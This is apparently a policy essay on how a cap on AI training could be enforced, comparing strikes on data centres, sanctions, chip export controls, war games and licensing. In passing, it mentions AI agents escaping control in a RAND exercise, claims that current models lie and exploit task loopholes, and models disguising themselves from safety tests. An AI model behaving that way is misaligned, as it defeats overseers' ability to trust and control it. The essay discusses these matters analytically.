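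How many of the nine campaigns on Malin's list succeeded depends heavily on the definition of success. He counts six in which the attackers destroyed their targets. Yet he also lists Osirak among the attacks that missed key targets for lack of intelligence, even though Israel destroyed the reactor, its intended target. He reasonably counts the 2003 invasion of Iraq as a failure, since there was no programme left to destroy.

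Attackers also choose their targets, which biases the whole record. Iraq in 1981 and Syria in 2007 each had one critical site and an autocratic government, and neither was close to having a bomb. The model and tests in *Unfair fights* suggest that preventive conflict is most likely when a dominant power faces a state that is rising but still weak in conventional forces. The muted response to both Israeli raids is therefore poor evidence of how China or the United States would react to the bombing of a data centre.

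Almost no recorded attacks on nuclear programs have targeted a nuclear-armed state. The one clear exception in Fuhrmann's survey is the Scud missiles that Iraq fired at Dimona in 1991, which landed far from it. Some American officials called for strikes on the Soviet Union in the 1950s, and the Soviet Union seriously considered attacking China's nuclear sites in 1969, but neither country went ahead. This restraint fits the theory that such attacks are too dangerous to try, but it also leaves almost no evidence of what happens when a state tries one.

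An airstrike on a data centre would probably cause a shorter delay than one on a reactor, unless the attackers could also cut off the supply of new chips. Osirak was a single reactor that took years to build, and France declined to replace it, whereas an AI developer with a copy of its model can resume training elsewhere. Checking the evidence afterwards would also be harder. IAEA inspectors found traces of uranium at al-Kibar even after Syria had bulldozed it, but a burnt-out data centre would contain no comparable sign of how large a model its chips had been training.

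### What sanctions prevent

Researchers disagree about how often sanctions work. The standard dataset, in *Economic Sanctions Reconsidered* by Gary Hufbauer, Jeffrey Schott and colleagues (third edition, 2007), covers about 200 episodes and counts 34 per cent as at least partly successful. In *Why Economic Sanctions Do Not Work* (1997), the political scientist Robert Pape reviewed the 40 successes claimed in an earlier edition and accepted five. He rejected most of the others because the target gave in to military force or never gave in.

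Nicholas Miller argued in *The Secret Success of Nonproliferation Sanctions* (2014) that counts of this sort miss the governments that were deterred by the threat of sanctions. In the late 1970s the US Congress passed laws that made sanctions against states seeking nuclear weapons much more credible. Governments that depended on American trade or protection could see what they would lose by starting a weapons programme, so they didn't start one. The governments that went ahead had little to lose, so sanctions failed to stop them.

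This effect could be large. Suppose, as a hypothetical example, that 20 governments want nuclear weapons, 15 of them depend heavily on the United States, and the threat of sanctions deters all 15. The other five start programmes, suffer sanctions and carry on. Sanctions would have a recorded success rate of zero out of five, even though the threat of them prevented 15 of the 20 programmes.

Miller tested the argument on worldwide data from 1950 to 2000 and on a new dataset of American non-proliferation sanctions. He found that since the late 1970s sanctions had deterred states from starting programmes but had been ineffective at halting those already under way. His case studies were South Korea and Taiwan, which both relied on the United States for their defence and gave up weapons work under American pressure. Pakistan, by contrast, went on to test nuclear weapons in 1998. The United States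 had cut off aid in 1979 because of Pakistan's enrichment programme, restored it after the Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan and Washington needed Pakistani help, and cut it off again in 1990.

Deterrence of this kind is hard to prove, because proof requires knowing which governments would otherwise have tried. But if Miller is right, the threat of losing access to chips and markets could keep many middle-sized countries from ever exceeding a cap on AI training, though it might do little to stop a large state with a programme already running. An AI treaty signed today would face two such states from the start, the United States and China.

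### The ozone treaty

The Montreal Protocol of 1987, which phased out chemicals that damage the ozone layer, enforced its limits through trade restrictions. Members could not buy the controlled chemicals from countries outside the treaty, and later could not sell to them. Countries outside the treaty could avoid the ban by showing that they obeyed its limits. As more countries joined, staying out meant losing more customers and suppliers. South Korea, which had a growing electronics industry that used the chemicals, joined in 1992. Every member of the United Nations now belongs to the treaty.

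Besides the trade bans, countries complied because chemical companies were developing substitutes, which made the cost bearable. A fund paid for by rich countries has also spent several billion dollars helping poorer ones switch. When Russia and several of its neighbours missed their deadlines in the 1990s, the members combined limits on Russian exports with money to close the factories, and Russian production stopped at the end of 2000.

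Some producers still cheated. In 2018 a team led by the American atmospheric scientist Stephen Montzka reported that emissions of CFC-11, a banned chemical used in making foam, had been rising since 2012. Researchers used measurements from South Korea and Japan to trace a large part of the increase to eastern China. The Chinese government cracked down on the producers, and by 2019 emissions had fallen steeply. No other state had to coerce China, because its own regulators were willing to enforce the ban once outsiders had shown them the violation.

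Unlike CFC production, large training runs release nothing that a foreign weather station could detect. A bigger difference is that frontier AI has no substitute as cheap and as good as the substitutes for CFCs were. AI is the easier case only in its supply chain, since advanced chips come from far fewer companies than refrigerants did.

### American chip controls on China

The United States already uses that supply chain against China. In October 2022 it barred American companies from selling chips to China that exceeded set levels of performance and communication speed. Nvidia responded with the H800, a version of the H100 with links between chips slow enough to stay under the limit. A year later the Commerce Department changed the formula to cover the H800, and Nvidia designed the weaker H20. The Trump administration blocked the H20 in April 2025, allowed it that summer in exchange for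 15 per cent of the revenue, and in December 2025 decided to allow the much stronger H200 for a 25 per cent share. Few Chinese buyers could have predicted these changes, and a threat of sanctions works best when the target can predict it.

These chip export controls are meant to slow China down. They don't enforce a treaty cap, because China never agreed to one, and China can't get them lifted by promising to train smaller models. The ozone treaty, by contrast, let countries outside it avoid its trade restrictions by meeting its limits. A treaty that capped training could impose the same chip controls only if China broke the cap. That would give China a reason to comply, but it would also let China buy better chips while it did.

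The chips get through in large numbers. In *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025), Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist estimate that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand were smuggled into China in 2024, with a middle estimate of 140,000. The middle estimate would fill the undeclared building in the earlier example 14 times. The wide range shows how little anyone outside the trade knows. In December 2025, American prosecutors announced that they had broken up one network that had exported, or tried to export, at least $160 million worth of H100s and H200s. Chinese companies can also rent chips in other countries, a gap that the US government moved to close only in November 2026.

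The controls have still had some effect. Liang Wenfeng, the founder of DeepSeek, said in 2024 that his company's problem was the ban on advanced chips, not money. An American official told Congress in June 2025 that Huawei, the main Chinese alternative to Nvidia, could make at most 200,000 AI chips that year, far fewer than Nvidia was selling. Epoch AI estimated in early 2026 that Chinese models had trailed the American frontier by about seven months on average since 2023. It is unclear how much of that gap the chip controls caused, because American companies also had more money and an earlier start.

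Slowing a country's AI development is much easier than keeping it below a fixed limit. DeepSeek trained its V3 model, the basis of R1, on 2,048 H800s, chips Nvidia had designed to sell legally to China. R1 took about four times as many operations as MIRI's cap would allow. To enforce that cap, export controls would have had to start years earlier and cover much weaker chips. Chips already in China would also have had to be recovered, which export controls cannot do.

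China has retaliated, so far without violence. It restricted exports of gallium and germanium in 2023, and in 2025 it restricted exports of rare earths, which foreign carmakers and arms manufacturers need. In November 2025 the two governments suspended some of their newest restrictions for a year. So China, which had leverage of a kind that Iraq and Syria lacked, got part of the pressure removed.

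The export controls are also, in practice, direct regulation. The US government tells Nvidia what it may sell and prosecutes smugglers it can reach in American courts, rather than ordering China to do anything. This works because Nvidia is an American company, and it will work less well as Huawei improves.

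## Models and exercises on attacks against AI data centres

No state has yet attacked a data centre to enforce a limit on AI training, so estimates of what such an attack would achieve must come from calculation and simulation. The simplest calculation is of how much time the enforcing states would have.

### The time available to respond

The table shows how long a training run takes if each H100 performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, which is 40 per cent of its peak speed, as before. The cap in MIRI's draft treaty is 10²⁴ operations. The last column is for 5 × 10²⁶ operations, Epoch AI's rough estimate of what it took to train Grok 4, one of the largest models of 2025.

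| H100 chips | 10²⁴ operations | 10²⁵ operations | 5 × 10²⁶ operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 5 years | 50 years | 2,500 years |
| 1,000 | 29 days | 9.5 months | 40 years |
| 10,000 | 3 days | 29 days | 4 years |
| 100,000 | 7 hours | 3 days | 5 months |

Even if another member complained on the first day of the run and the Executive Council decided instantly, the draft's deadlines could leave inspectors six days away, and any cluster of more than about 4,800 H100s would pass the cap before they arrived. A cap of 10²⁵ would raise that number to 48,000, but it would also permit more capable models.

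To prevent a breach of a low cap, governments therefore have to act before the run begins, while the developer is still buying chips and putting up the building. Even the fastest construction takes about four months, which gives diplomats much more time than the run does. But at that stage the site hasn't trained anything. A treaty member would already be breaking the draft's rule on unmonitored chips, whereas an attack on a non-member's half-finished building would plainly be preventive.

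The last column shows that the site with 10,000 chips breaks the cap in three days but needs four years to match the scale of Grok 4. A low cap can therefore give early warning, leaving plenty of time for inspections and sanctions, provided the enforcing states respond to a breach by investigating rather than bombing at once. Better algorithms shorten that time. If they keep cutting the operations needed for a given capability by two-thirds a year, a developer who started two years later could get the same result in about five months.

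### How long a strike would delay a great power

One researcher has tried to estimate how far attacks on computing capacity would set back American or Chinese progress towards superintelligence, and published the results on an internet forum with the code. The model starts from a forecast of the world's AI computing capacity, which the researcher divides between countries using Epoch AI's data. In the model, China's share falls from about 14 per cent now to 9 per cent by the date of the attack, assuming that the United States will have partly shut off smuggling and the renting of chips abroad.

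The rate of software improvement comes from a forecast by the AI Futures Project, a research group. "Effective compute" combines hardware and software, so halving the number of operations an algorithm needs counts the same as doubling the number of chips. The researcher picks a level of effective compute at which superintelligence becomes possible, removes some of a country's chips on a chosen date, and calculates how much later the country reaches that level.

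In the smallest of the three sizes of attack, the attacker destroys either the largest data centres or the factories that make advanced chips. Destroying 50 to 90 per cent of a country's existing capacity has little effect, because each year the country installs more than it did the year before. Suppose, for illustration, that a country has 100 units of capacity and would have 250 in a year and 625 in two. If an attack destroys 90 units but the factories keep delivering chips, the country has 36 per cent less capacity after one year than it would otherwise have had, and 14 per cent less after two.

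Attacking chip factories instead of data centres gives a peak delay nearly ten times as long, but only if the attack comes early. By the time anyone has evidence of very powerful models, the target country already owns most of the chips it needs.

The medium attack destroys both data centres and factories. The maximum delay is not much longer, but the attack stays effective until later, because a country that has lost its stock of chips depends more on new ones. In the largest attack, the first strike destroys 90 per cent of capacity, and the attacker then destroys 90 per cent of whatever the country adds each month. This works much better, but it would mean bombing a great power's home territory for years.

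The author's rough overall estimate is a delay of one to five years. No scenario produced a delay of more than three years when the attack came in the last year before superintelligence. An attacker would have to hit dozens of sites to cause a delay of several years, and some sites would need more than one strike.

The target can also recover much of the loss by reorganising. In the author's scenario, the government seizes nine-tenths of the country's surviving computing capacity and gives it to the leading developer, which stops serving customers and uses all of it for research. Before the attack, customers use 37 per cent of that developer's capacity, so if the developer has a fifth of the national total, it has 12.6 per cent of the total available for research. If an attack destroys 80 per cent of the country's capacity and the developer receives nine-tenths of the rest, it has 18 per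 cent of the old total for research, more than before the attack. In the model, concentrating capacity this way nearly cancels the effect of the medium attack, and some of the smaller attacks leave the leading developer better off than with no attack.

The author concludes that strikes delay a determined state but cannot deny it superintelligence, because the state builds new data centres, concentrates its remaining chips, and benefits from algorithms that need fewer of them. Its researchers also keep what they have learned and can go on experimenting with the surviving hardware.

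The value of a delay depends on how people use it. If safety research lowered the chance of catastrophe by a tenth each year, a two-year delay would remove 19 per cent of the risk, rather than the 30 per cent assumed in the earlier calculation. For a target with a powerful ally, the chance of catastrophe at which a strike becomes worthwhile would then rise from 8.3 to 13 per cent.

The author doubts that the time gained would be even that useful. A country under attack would move its AI projects into hardened sites under military or intelligence control and work on whatever might defeat the new threat, roughly as Iraq did after losing its Osirak reactor. A supporter of force could answer that two years might be enough to negotiate a treaty, but the author expects a monitoring regime accepted "at gunpoint" to create intense pressure to cheat. Inspectors did disarm Iraq under such a regime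 after 1991, but Iraq had just lost a war.

### How much the estimate depends on its assumptions

Some of the assumptions probably make strikes look less effective than they would be. In the model, the target continues construction as planned after a strike. The author admits that private investors and insurers would be wary of financing or insuring buildings that another country might bomb. The government might pay instead, but if it didn't, the delay would be longer.

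The assumption about software matters even more. The three-year limit depends on an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems do a growing share of the research and improve the algorithms very quickly. The delay from losing chips would last longer if software improved slowly, and would be even shorter if the explosion were faster.

The model also leaves out much of what could go wrong for the attacker. The researcher sets the share of capacity destroyed, so every simulated attack succeeds to that degree, and the target does not retaliate. A real attack on dozens of sites in the United States or China would very likely lead to attacks on the attacker's own data centres, and perhaps to a general war. Such a war might delay superintelligence by more than the model indicates, by wrecking the industry in both countries, but few governments would accept that as a way of enforcing a treaty. The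 estimate therefore bears on r, the share of the risk that a strike removes, but not on q, the chance that the strike leads to a wider war.

Several researchers gave the author feedback, but there is no sign of formal peer review, and the exact figures deserve little weight. The finding that capacity grows back is more reliable, because it follows from any forecast in which chip production keeps growing quickly and the attacker can't stop it.

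The model also shows that strikes do the most damage early, when there is the least evidence to justify them. Kreps and Fuhrmann found a similar pattern in past attacks on nuclear programmes. A government that waited for proof that a rival was close to superintelligence would attack when doing so would delay the rival least.

An attack would also be harder for China than for the United States. The author considers a Chinese attack on American AI almost infeasible, because China would have to hit far more targets with armed forces less able to operate overseas. It would also damage its own chip supply, since Chinese developers rely on the same factories. The United States would have fewer sites to hit in China, but it would still be attacking dozens of sites in a nuclear-armed country. Mutual deterrence is weak when one side can barely carry out its threat. However, China's difficulty suggests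 that American AI already has some of the resilience that Frelinger and Mueller want to build.

### A coalition against a small third state

The researcher modelled attacks between the United States and China, the two governments that would lead MIRI's Executive Council. A treaty coalition led by both would more often face a smaller country, and the conclusion that strikes only cause delay is much weaker in that case.

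A small state might have one or two large sites, so a single strike could destroy nearly all its capacity. It also can't make advanced chips. If the coalition stopped selling them, the country in the earlier example would stay at 10 units after a strike destroyed 90 of its 100. Strikes fail against a great power mainly because it replaces what it has lost. An embargo could largely prevent a small state from doing so, without attacks on chip factories.

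The same embargo might make the strike unnecessary if it came early enough. The United States has already tried to ration chips to countries that are not its rivals. According to Rhodium Group's *Silent Saboteurs*, a framework from early 2025 would have capped exports of computing power to "Tier 2" countries and required American cloud companies to keep at least half their capacity in the United States. Countries that wanted to become AI hubs would have had to align with American standards. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it was rescinding the rule. A treaty coalition could revive a similar rule, which would have more legitimacy if the caps also applied to the countries setting them.

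If 10,000 H100s are already in the building, an embargo comes too late, and the coalition is left with inspection, bargaining or force. Even a successful strike would not solve the problem permanently. If 1,000 chips survived and algorithms kept improving at the rate MIRI estimates, those chips could do after three years what 27,000 could do on the day of the strike. Smuggled chips would add to that capacity.

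This assumes that the United States and China stay on the same side. If either sold chips to the target or promised to defend it, the coalition would again face the harder kind of case. A small state with nuclear weapons would be dangerous from the start. The model's author also mentions the reverse case, in which a nuclear power with little AI of its own threatens American and Chinese projects because it has no other way to influence them.

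### What exercises can show about escalation

Researchers can't learn from a model of chips how officials would react to an attack when frightened, so some ask people to play the officials. RAND has done this most systematically, in a series called "Day After AGI". Rich Girven, who describes the series for RAND, counts 52 runs of nine scenarios and more than 1,400 hours of play. He says its aim is "not prediction but preparedness".

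*Infinite Potential—Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes a two-hour exercise in which 10 to 16 people play senior members of the US National Security Council and a facilitator plays the national security adviser. The players get a briefing on a crisis set 12 to 18 months in the future and debate what to recommend to the president. They then repeat the process after the crisis changes, usually for the worse.

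In a RAND exercise, a cyberattack on vehicles, robots and infrastructure kills 26 people in Los Angeles, and nobody knows who is responsible. A week later the government learns that AI agents outside anyone's control carried out the attack. RAND ran the exercise four times, starting in spring 2025, with 50 players in all. Seventeen were current or former government officials and the rest were analysts.

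The players' recommendations depended on whom they blamed for the attack. If China was responsible, they considered it an act of war and wanted an assertive response that would also forestall Chinese moves in places such as the Taiwan Strait. If a rogue AI was responsible, they wanted to work with China quickly to lock down networks. They thought it would be very hard to do both. When they were unsure whether more attacks were coming, they leaned towards more aggressive measures.

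This weakens the case for using covert sabotage to enforce a limit. Hendrycks and Khoja argue that sabotage can deter even if nobody knows who did it, but these players found it hard to choose a response until they knew. A government in their position could mobilise against a country that had nothing to do with the attack.

*Infinite Potential—Insights from the Two Moonshots Scenario* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes six runs of a scenario closer to a contest over AI training. The players first learn that China's Communist Party has decided to spend $200 billion on reaching AGI within 12 months. Then an American company claims to have already reached AGI and asks for government support.

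Many players wanted to invest more and relax energy rules so that American developers could move faster. They disagreed about how dangerous it would be to come second. Players who worried most about falling behind recommended countering China's progress or speeding up America's. Those who worried more about safety were willing to give up some of the American lead to reach an understanding with China. Those who thought the first country to reach AGI would gain an advantage favoured more aggressive action, fast enough to bypass the government's usual procedures. Even within groups advising the same president, players therefore disagreed about p, the chance in the earlier calculation that a project ends in catastrophe.

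These exercises can't show how often an attack would lead to escalation. All the players in the Robot Insurgency runs played the American side, and the organisers wrote the second turn in advance, so no Chinese team could retaliate or back down. Smith and colleagues leave the search for trends to later work, once RAND has run each scenario enough times.

In Intelligence Rising, a role-playing game about the future of AI, opposing teams play the American and Chinese governments and leading technology companies. Ross Gruetzemacher, Shahar Avin and colleagues drew on 43 games in *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (2024) and found that races to build more powerful AI were destabilising and that cybersecurity mattered a great deal. Players often reached international agreements, but these were hard to maintain. This fits the theory that governments struggle to make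 credible promises during a race. But the evidence comes from the facilitators' recollections, and they did not set out to measure how often an attack on a data centre leads to war.

Older research suggests a lower risk that cyberattacks will escalate to violence. Jacquelyn Schneider reviewed American war games from 2011 to 2016 in *Cyber and Crisis Escalation* (2017) and found that players mostly did not answer cyberattacks with force. In a survey experiment she published with Sarah Kreps in 2019, Americans were less willing to retaliate for a cyberattack than for a conventional attack with the same effects. RAND's players may have been more willing to talk of war because the attack in their scenario had killed people. Sabotage that only ruins a training run might well not provoke a violent response, although none of these studies tested this.

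*Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) reports that negotiations between governments were too slow to help during the simulated crises, and that the governments depended on whatever information the developer chose to share. A treaty procedure that has to work within days would need standing inspectors and rules agreed in advance. Even a regulator with full power over a developer would need a legal right to its records.

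### The proposed exercise on stopping China

*Superpowers and AGI*, published in August 2026 by the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, assumes that AGI is imminent or already exists. One of its nine recommendations is to rehearse, in a simulated crisis, the circumstances in which the United States might act to keep China from building AGI and the means it might use. Another is to create diplomatic channels on AI with China and with allies.

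Much of the coverage did not match the report. The headline of TechRadar's *Bomb Chinese data centers to prevent development of AGI* attributes this advice to a former Obama administration official, Jacob Stokes, who is the report's lead author. The OECD's incident database has an AI-generated entry with a similar title, *US Think Tank Proposes Military Strikes on Chinese AI Data Centers*.

Stokes discusses attacks with missiles and bombs, but none of the nine recommendations is to carry one out. In the passage that TechRadar quotes, he calls such attacks the "most dangerous" option, with the most risk of escalation. He also refers there to sabotaging "the leading state's AGI systems", which reads more like a list of options for whichever country is behind than advice to attack China. Still, at an event on the report, he urged American agencies to start working out what intelligence would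 justify extreme measures. Critics are entitled to find it alarming that he wants the government to prepare for that decision.

*Military strikes on China's data centers*, published in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, treats the report as a sign that American efforts to contain Chinese technology have moved into "fantasies of force", and warns that people who write such things may later hold office. An exercise could therefore raise tension before any attack if Chinese officials took it as a statement of intent. Keeping the exercise secret would prevent this only until someone leaked it.

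CNAS proposes an exercise to study rivalry. China has accepted no treaty cap, so the exercise would show how American officials, with no inspection report or agreed procedure to rely on, might try to keep a competitor from getting ahead. CNAS notes that AGI may not arrive at a single, observable moment, so the exercise would also have to address the possibility that officials would not know when to intervene.

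An exercise on treaty enforcement would need teams for the United States, China, the inspectorate, the accused state and its allies, all free to respond to one another. The organisers could simulate the same suspected breach many times, telling some groups of players that the accused state had signed the treaty and others that it hadn't. They could then count how often each version ended in an attack or a wider war.

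## How licensing would limit training, compared with a treaty cap

A government can stop a training run on its own territory without attacking anything, by making large runs illegal without a licence and closing down any company that starts one anyway. In May 2023, Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, told a US Senate subcommittee that a new agency should license AI work "above a certain scale of capabilities" and take the licence away from companies that broke its safety standards.

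Two months later, Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues (2023), in *Frontier AI Regulation*, gave three reasons for treating the most capable models differently from other software. Dangerous abilities can appear without warning, developers can't reliably prevent misuse of a model they have released, and copies spread quickly. The group, which included people from OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft, wanted governments to set safety standards, make developers register and report, and enforce the standards, possibly through licensing. They were more willing to require a licence for releasing a model than for training one, and they warned against both overregulation and moving too slowly.

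By May 2025 Altman had changed his mind, and he told another Senate committee that requiring government approval before release would be disastrous for America's lead in AI.

Later proposals moved away from regulating individual models. In a 2025 essay for the Carnegie Endowment, the legal scholar Ketan Ramakrishnan and Dean Ball, who has worked on AI policy in the White House, argued for regulating the company instead. A law could cover any company that spends more than a set amount on AI research each year. The regulator would look at how the company protects its models from theft and how it uses them internally, much as a bank regulator looks at a whole bank rather than each loan.

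*Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* (2026), a blueprint from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, would require companies to report to the US federal government every quarter on how far they have automated their own AI research, and to report any material change within four business days. In a fictional case that the group wrote to illustrate the blueprint, a start-up comes under the law when it plans a training run at about four times the compute threshold, having also spent over $100 million on training in the previous year.

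Other proposals differ over who should regulate. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, suggested an industry body modelled on the one that oversees American stockbrokers, while Ramzanali and Lenhart want Congress to create an expert agency. Martin and Kelly (2026), in *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)*, argue that governments can constrain both development and deployment in ways that outsiders can verify and audit. If they are right, a licence could cover the training run as well as the finished product.

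### The steps of a licence

A developer first registers with the agency, stating who it is, where its chips are and what it plans to train. A Lawfare article on licence design points out that a government can require a licence at three stages: when a company assembles the hardware, when it trains the model, and when it releases it. The campaign group ControlAI would also license the owners of large computing facilities and make them check their customers, much as banks do. The agency would then hear about a large run from the data centre's owner even if the developer did not report it.

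The developer also has to know whether it needs a licence. *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* (De Mooy, 2026) recommends a public threshold based on either computing power or capability. American export controls have worked this way for decades. Their thresholds for encryption strength and computer speed are public, while the government's methods of assessment stay classified.

Safety evidence is the hardest part of a training licence, because the model doesn't exist yet. The developer can test smaller models, predict what the larger one will be able to do, and describe its own security. Once training ends, testers can test the model itself for dangerous abilities and check whether its developer can control it. Anderljung and colleagues consider these checks a minimum, along with scrutiny by outside experts. An agency could get some of this evidence earlier by licensing the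 run in stages, so that the developer has to stop at a third of the planned compute, submit the unfinished model for testing, and wait for permission to continue.

The agency then approves the run, refuses it or attaches conditions. To do this fairly, it needs a published standard. The US government had none when it began restricting releases in June 2026, a practice that Americans for Responsible Innovation's *A Federal Framework for Governing Frontier AI* describes as de facto licensing. Ball complained in Hyperdimensional's *What Should Be Done* that nobody, including the administration, knew what a company had to do to get approval. He expected officials to refuse every request until they had a standard. The administration wrote a framework but still had not published it in mid-October, according to Conner's *The Many Open Questions* (2026).

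The agency also needs people who can evaluate the evidence. Third Way's *Check Before Launch* puts the budget of the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the US government's testing body, at $15 million. If each H100 rents for $2 an hour, a training run of 3 × 10²⁶ operations would cost about $400 million, so one applicant could spend more than 25 times the center's budget on a single model.

The courts may decide whether a developer must prove that its model is safe or the licensing agency must prove that it is dangerous. Drug companies and nuclear operators must show that their products and plants are safe. But in *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), which concerned a state board that approved films, the US Supreme Court held that a government licensing speech must decide promptly, go to court to defend a refusal, and carry the burden of proof. American courts haven't settled whether AI models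 or their outputs count as speech. If models or outputs do count, the agency might have to prove that a model is dangerous, and it would have very little evidence at the training stage.

A licence could limit the size of the training run, require protection against theft, and ban the company from using the model for its own research until testing is finished. Inspectors would check that the company complies. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) suggests stationing full-time inspectors at AI companies, as the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission has done at every American nuclear power plant since 1978. It also points to the American financial regulator's whistleblower scheme, which pays whistleblowers 10 to 30 per cent of the penalties the regulator collects and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010.

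If the company breaks a condition, the agency suspends the licence. The June order against Anthropic shows how crude this can be without a proper procedure. According to Rasser, the Commerce Department's letter came after a 24-hour scramble over a reported way around the safeguards on two models. It barred Anthropic from providing them to any foreign person, including its own foreign staff. Anthropic complained that the letter did not explain the security concern, and saw no way to comply except to turn the models off for everyone. Rasser wants a statutory agency that can match its emergency powers to the problem. Suspending a training run should do less damage than withdrawing a model, because no customers lose a service and the developer can save its work and resume later.

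The developer should then be able to appeal. The Cato Institute's *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach* goes further and would require the government to defend any shutdown before a judge. It also calls for a clear threshold for action and cites a draft from Anthropic that defines catastrophic risk as a material contribution to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage. The paper accepts that strong protections for companies would slow the response to an emergency. A temporary order could reduce the delay. American federal judges can already issue one without hearing the other side, and it normally lapses after 14 days.

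### One run under both systems

Suppose an American company plans a training run of 3 × 10²⁶ operations on 100,000 H100s, which would take about 87 days at the rate used earlier. If the United States had joined MIRI's draft treaty, the run would be 300 times the cap and illegal, however strong the company's evidence of safety. Under a licensing law with a trigger of 10²⁶ operations, the company would have to apply for a license, and the agency might well grant it.

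| | Treaty cap of 10²⁴ operations | Licence required above 10²⁶ |
|---|---|---|
| Who has to obey | Member governments and, through their laws, everyone on their territory | Developers within one government's reach |
| What matters as evidence | The number of operations | Whether the model is likely to be safe |
| When a secret run passes the limit | After 7 hours | After 29 days |
| Who stops it | The host government, or other states if it refuses | The regulator |
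| Main cost of error | Loses the benefits of safe large models | Lets a dangerous model through |

Inspectors can count operations without understanding the model, which makes a cap much easier to apply than licensing. But the count is a poor measure of how dangerous a model is. A model that predicts the weather and one that plans cyberattacks might use the same number of operations, and a licensing agency could treat them differently.

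A government willing to act can stop the run equally quickly under either system, but the legal position of a secret run differs slightly. An unlicensed developer breaks the law on the first day if it intends to pass 10²⁶, but the agency may have trouble proving that intent until day 29, which would leave it 58 days before the model was finished. Under the treaty, inspectors should be at any site with 100,000 chips before a run begins.

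Licensing and a treaty cap also lead to different mistakes. Suppose developers apply for licences to train 50 models a year, and one proposed model in 1,000 would cause a catastrophe. The agency's tests catch 80 per cent of the dangerous models and wrongly reject 10 per cent of the safe ones. The agency would approve a catastrophic model about once a century and reject about five safe models a year, while the cap would block all 50. Given these numbers, most people would probably choose licensing.

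If one model in 20 would cause a catastrophe, the same agency would approve a dangerous model about every two years, and the cap looks far better. If dangerous models could also disguise themselves, so that the tests rejected only 10 per cent of them, the agency would approve more than two a year. These numbers are invented, but they show that the choice between licensing and a cap depends on how common dangerous models are and how many the tests miss.

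The main argument for checking models beforehand is that a wrongly approved model may do irreversible harm, while a wrongly refused developer can come back with better evidence. Common Dreams' *Postpone the AI Public Offerings Until Congress Acts* makes this case by comparing AI with a chemical plant. Insurance and compensation funds can pay the victims of an explosion, but they are adequate only if money can make up for the harm.

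### How thresholds age

As algorithms improve, a fixed compute threshold permits more capable models, whether it is set by law or by treaty. *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (2024), by Anson Ho and colleagues at Epoch AI, examined models from 2012 to 2023. It estimated that the compute needed for a given level of performance halved about every eight months, with a plausible range of 5 to 14 months. In January 2025 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, guessed that the rate of improvement had reached about fourfold a year.

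The table shows how many operations a developer would need after four years to match a model that takes 10²⁶ today.

| Rate of improvement | Operations needed after four years |
|---|---|
| Halving every 14 months | 9 × 10²⁴ |
| Halving every 8 months | 1.6 × 10²⁴ |
| Threefold a year | 1.2 × 10²⁴ |
| Fourfold a year | 4 × 10²³ |
| Halving every 5 months | 1.3 × 10²³ |

If the computation needed to reach a given capability fell by a factor of three each year, a developer could match the model trained with 3 × 10²⁶ operations using only 10²⁶ after one year. That would bring the computation needed for an equally capable model down to the licensing threshold almost as soon as the law was in place. Bringing it under MIRI's cap would take a little over five years.

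An agency can lower its trigger, but it then has to supervise more developers. At 1.2 × 10²⁴ operations, anyone with 1,000 H100s could reach the trigger in about 35 days. A rule based on a company's spending avoids some of this, because a large developer stays covered however efficient its models become. But it misses a small company that uses the new algorithms to do on a small budget what only a large developer could do before. In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, Fist, Khan and colleagues instead propose setting thresholds for when the automation of AI research becomes dangerous, and giving companies that pass one an incentive to move resources from the riskiest work to safety or to spreading existing AI. Such thresholds would track the danger more directly than a count of operations, but would be much harder to measure.

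Ageing is less of a problem for a licence if the main worry is misuse. By the time a small company can build a model that finds software flaws as well as today's best, defenders may have used better models to fix those flaws. Under a cap, they would have no new, larger models to use. But better defences do little for people who worry about losing control of AI, since they may not trust the stronger models either.

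MIRI's answer is to restrict algorithmic research as well as compute. Scher reports that developers needed fewer than eight H100s, or about 10²¹ operations, for around half of the algorithmic innovations in the models Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. He knows of no way to find every cluster that small. Enforcement could still have some effect, because some of the most important innovations work differently at large scale, and testing them properly takes many more chips. People also tend to avoid work that could put them in prison. Scher guesses that a ban would cut effort on frontier AI research to between 1 and 10 per cent of its earlier level.

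If research effort fell to 10 per cent and progress slowed in proportion, MIRI's cap would block the 3 × 10²⁶ model for about 50 years instead of five. Scher calls the 10 per cent figure speculative, and proportional slowing is also a guess. AI systems could make both wrong, because he expects them to do a large share of the research by the time any treaty takes effect, and copies of a small model are harder to find than people. An ordinary licensing law wouldn't restrict this research, so progress would continue at the full rate and make the law's trigger outdated sooner.

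### Whether licensing is enough

MIRI thinks a licensing agency would fail because it couldn't judge whether a system is safe. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* rejects licensing on the grounds that nobody, including regulators and standards bodies, knows how to align advanced AI with human values. Training adjusts billions of numerical settings that nobody can read well enough to tell what the system will do in a new situation. Current models already lie to users and exploit loopholes in their tasks despite their developers' efforts. MIRI expects far harder problems to appear only in systems so capable that humanity couldn't recover from a failure. If so, an agency could test every earlier model thoroughly and still approve the one that escapes control.

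An agency that can't judge safety could refuse every application. If the law puts the burden of proof on developers and none of them can meet it, licensing works like a cap without a treaty. So uncertainty about safety is more a reason for a strict standard than against licensing.

This reply is politically weak, because a company that has spent billions on a data centre will press the agency to accept weaker evidence, and the agency has to resist that pressure with every application. Ball, in *No to laissez-faire on AI, yes to a light touch*, expects pressure from the industry's opponents too. He opposes a licensing body modelled on the US Food and Drug Administration, because he thinks the risks of a general-purpose technology are too varied for one body and the power to refuse is too great. A fixed cap gives officials less to negotiate in each case, although a government that no longer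 wanted the cap could leave the treaty or stop enforcing it.

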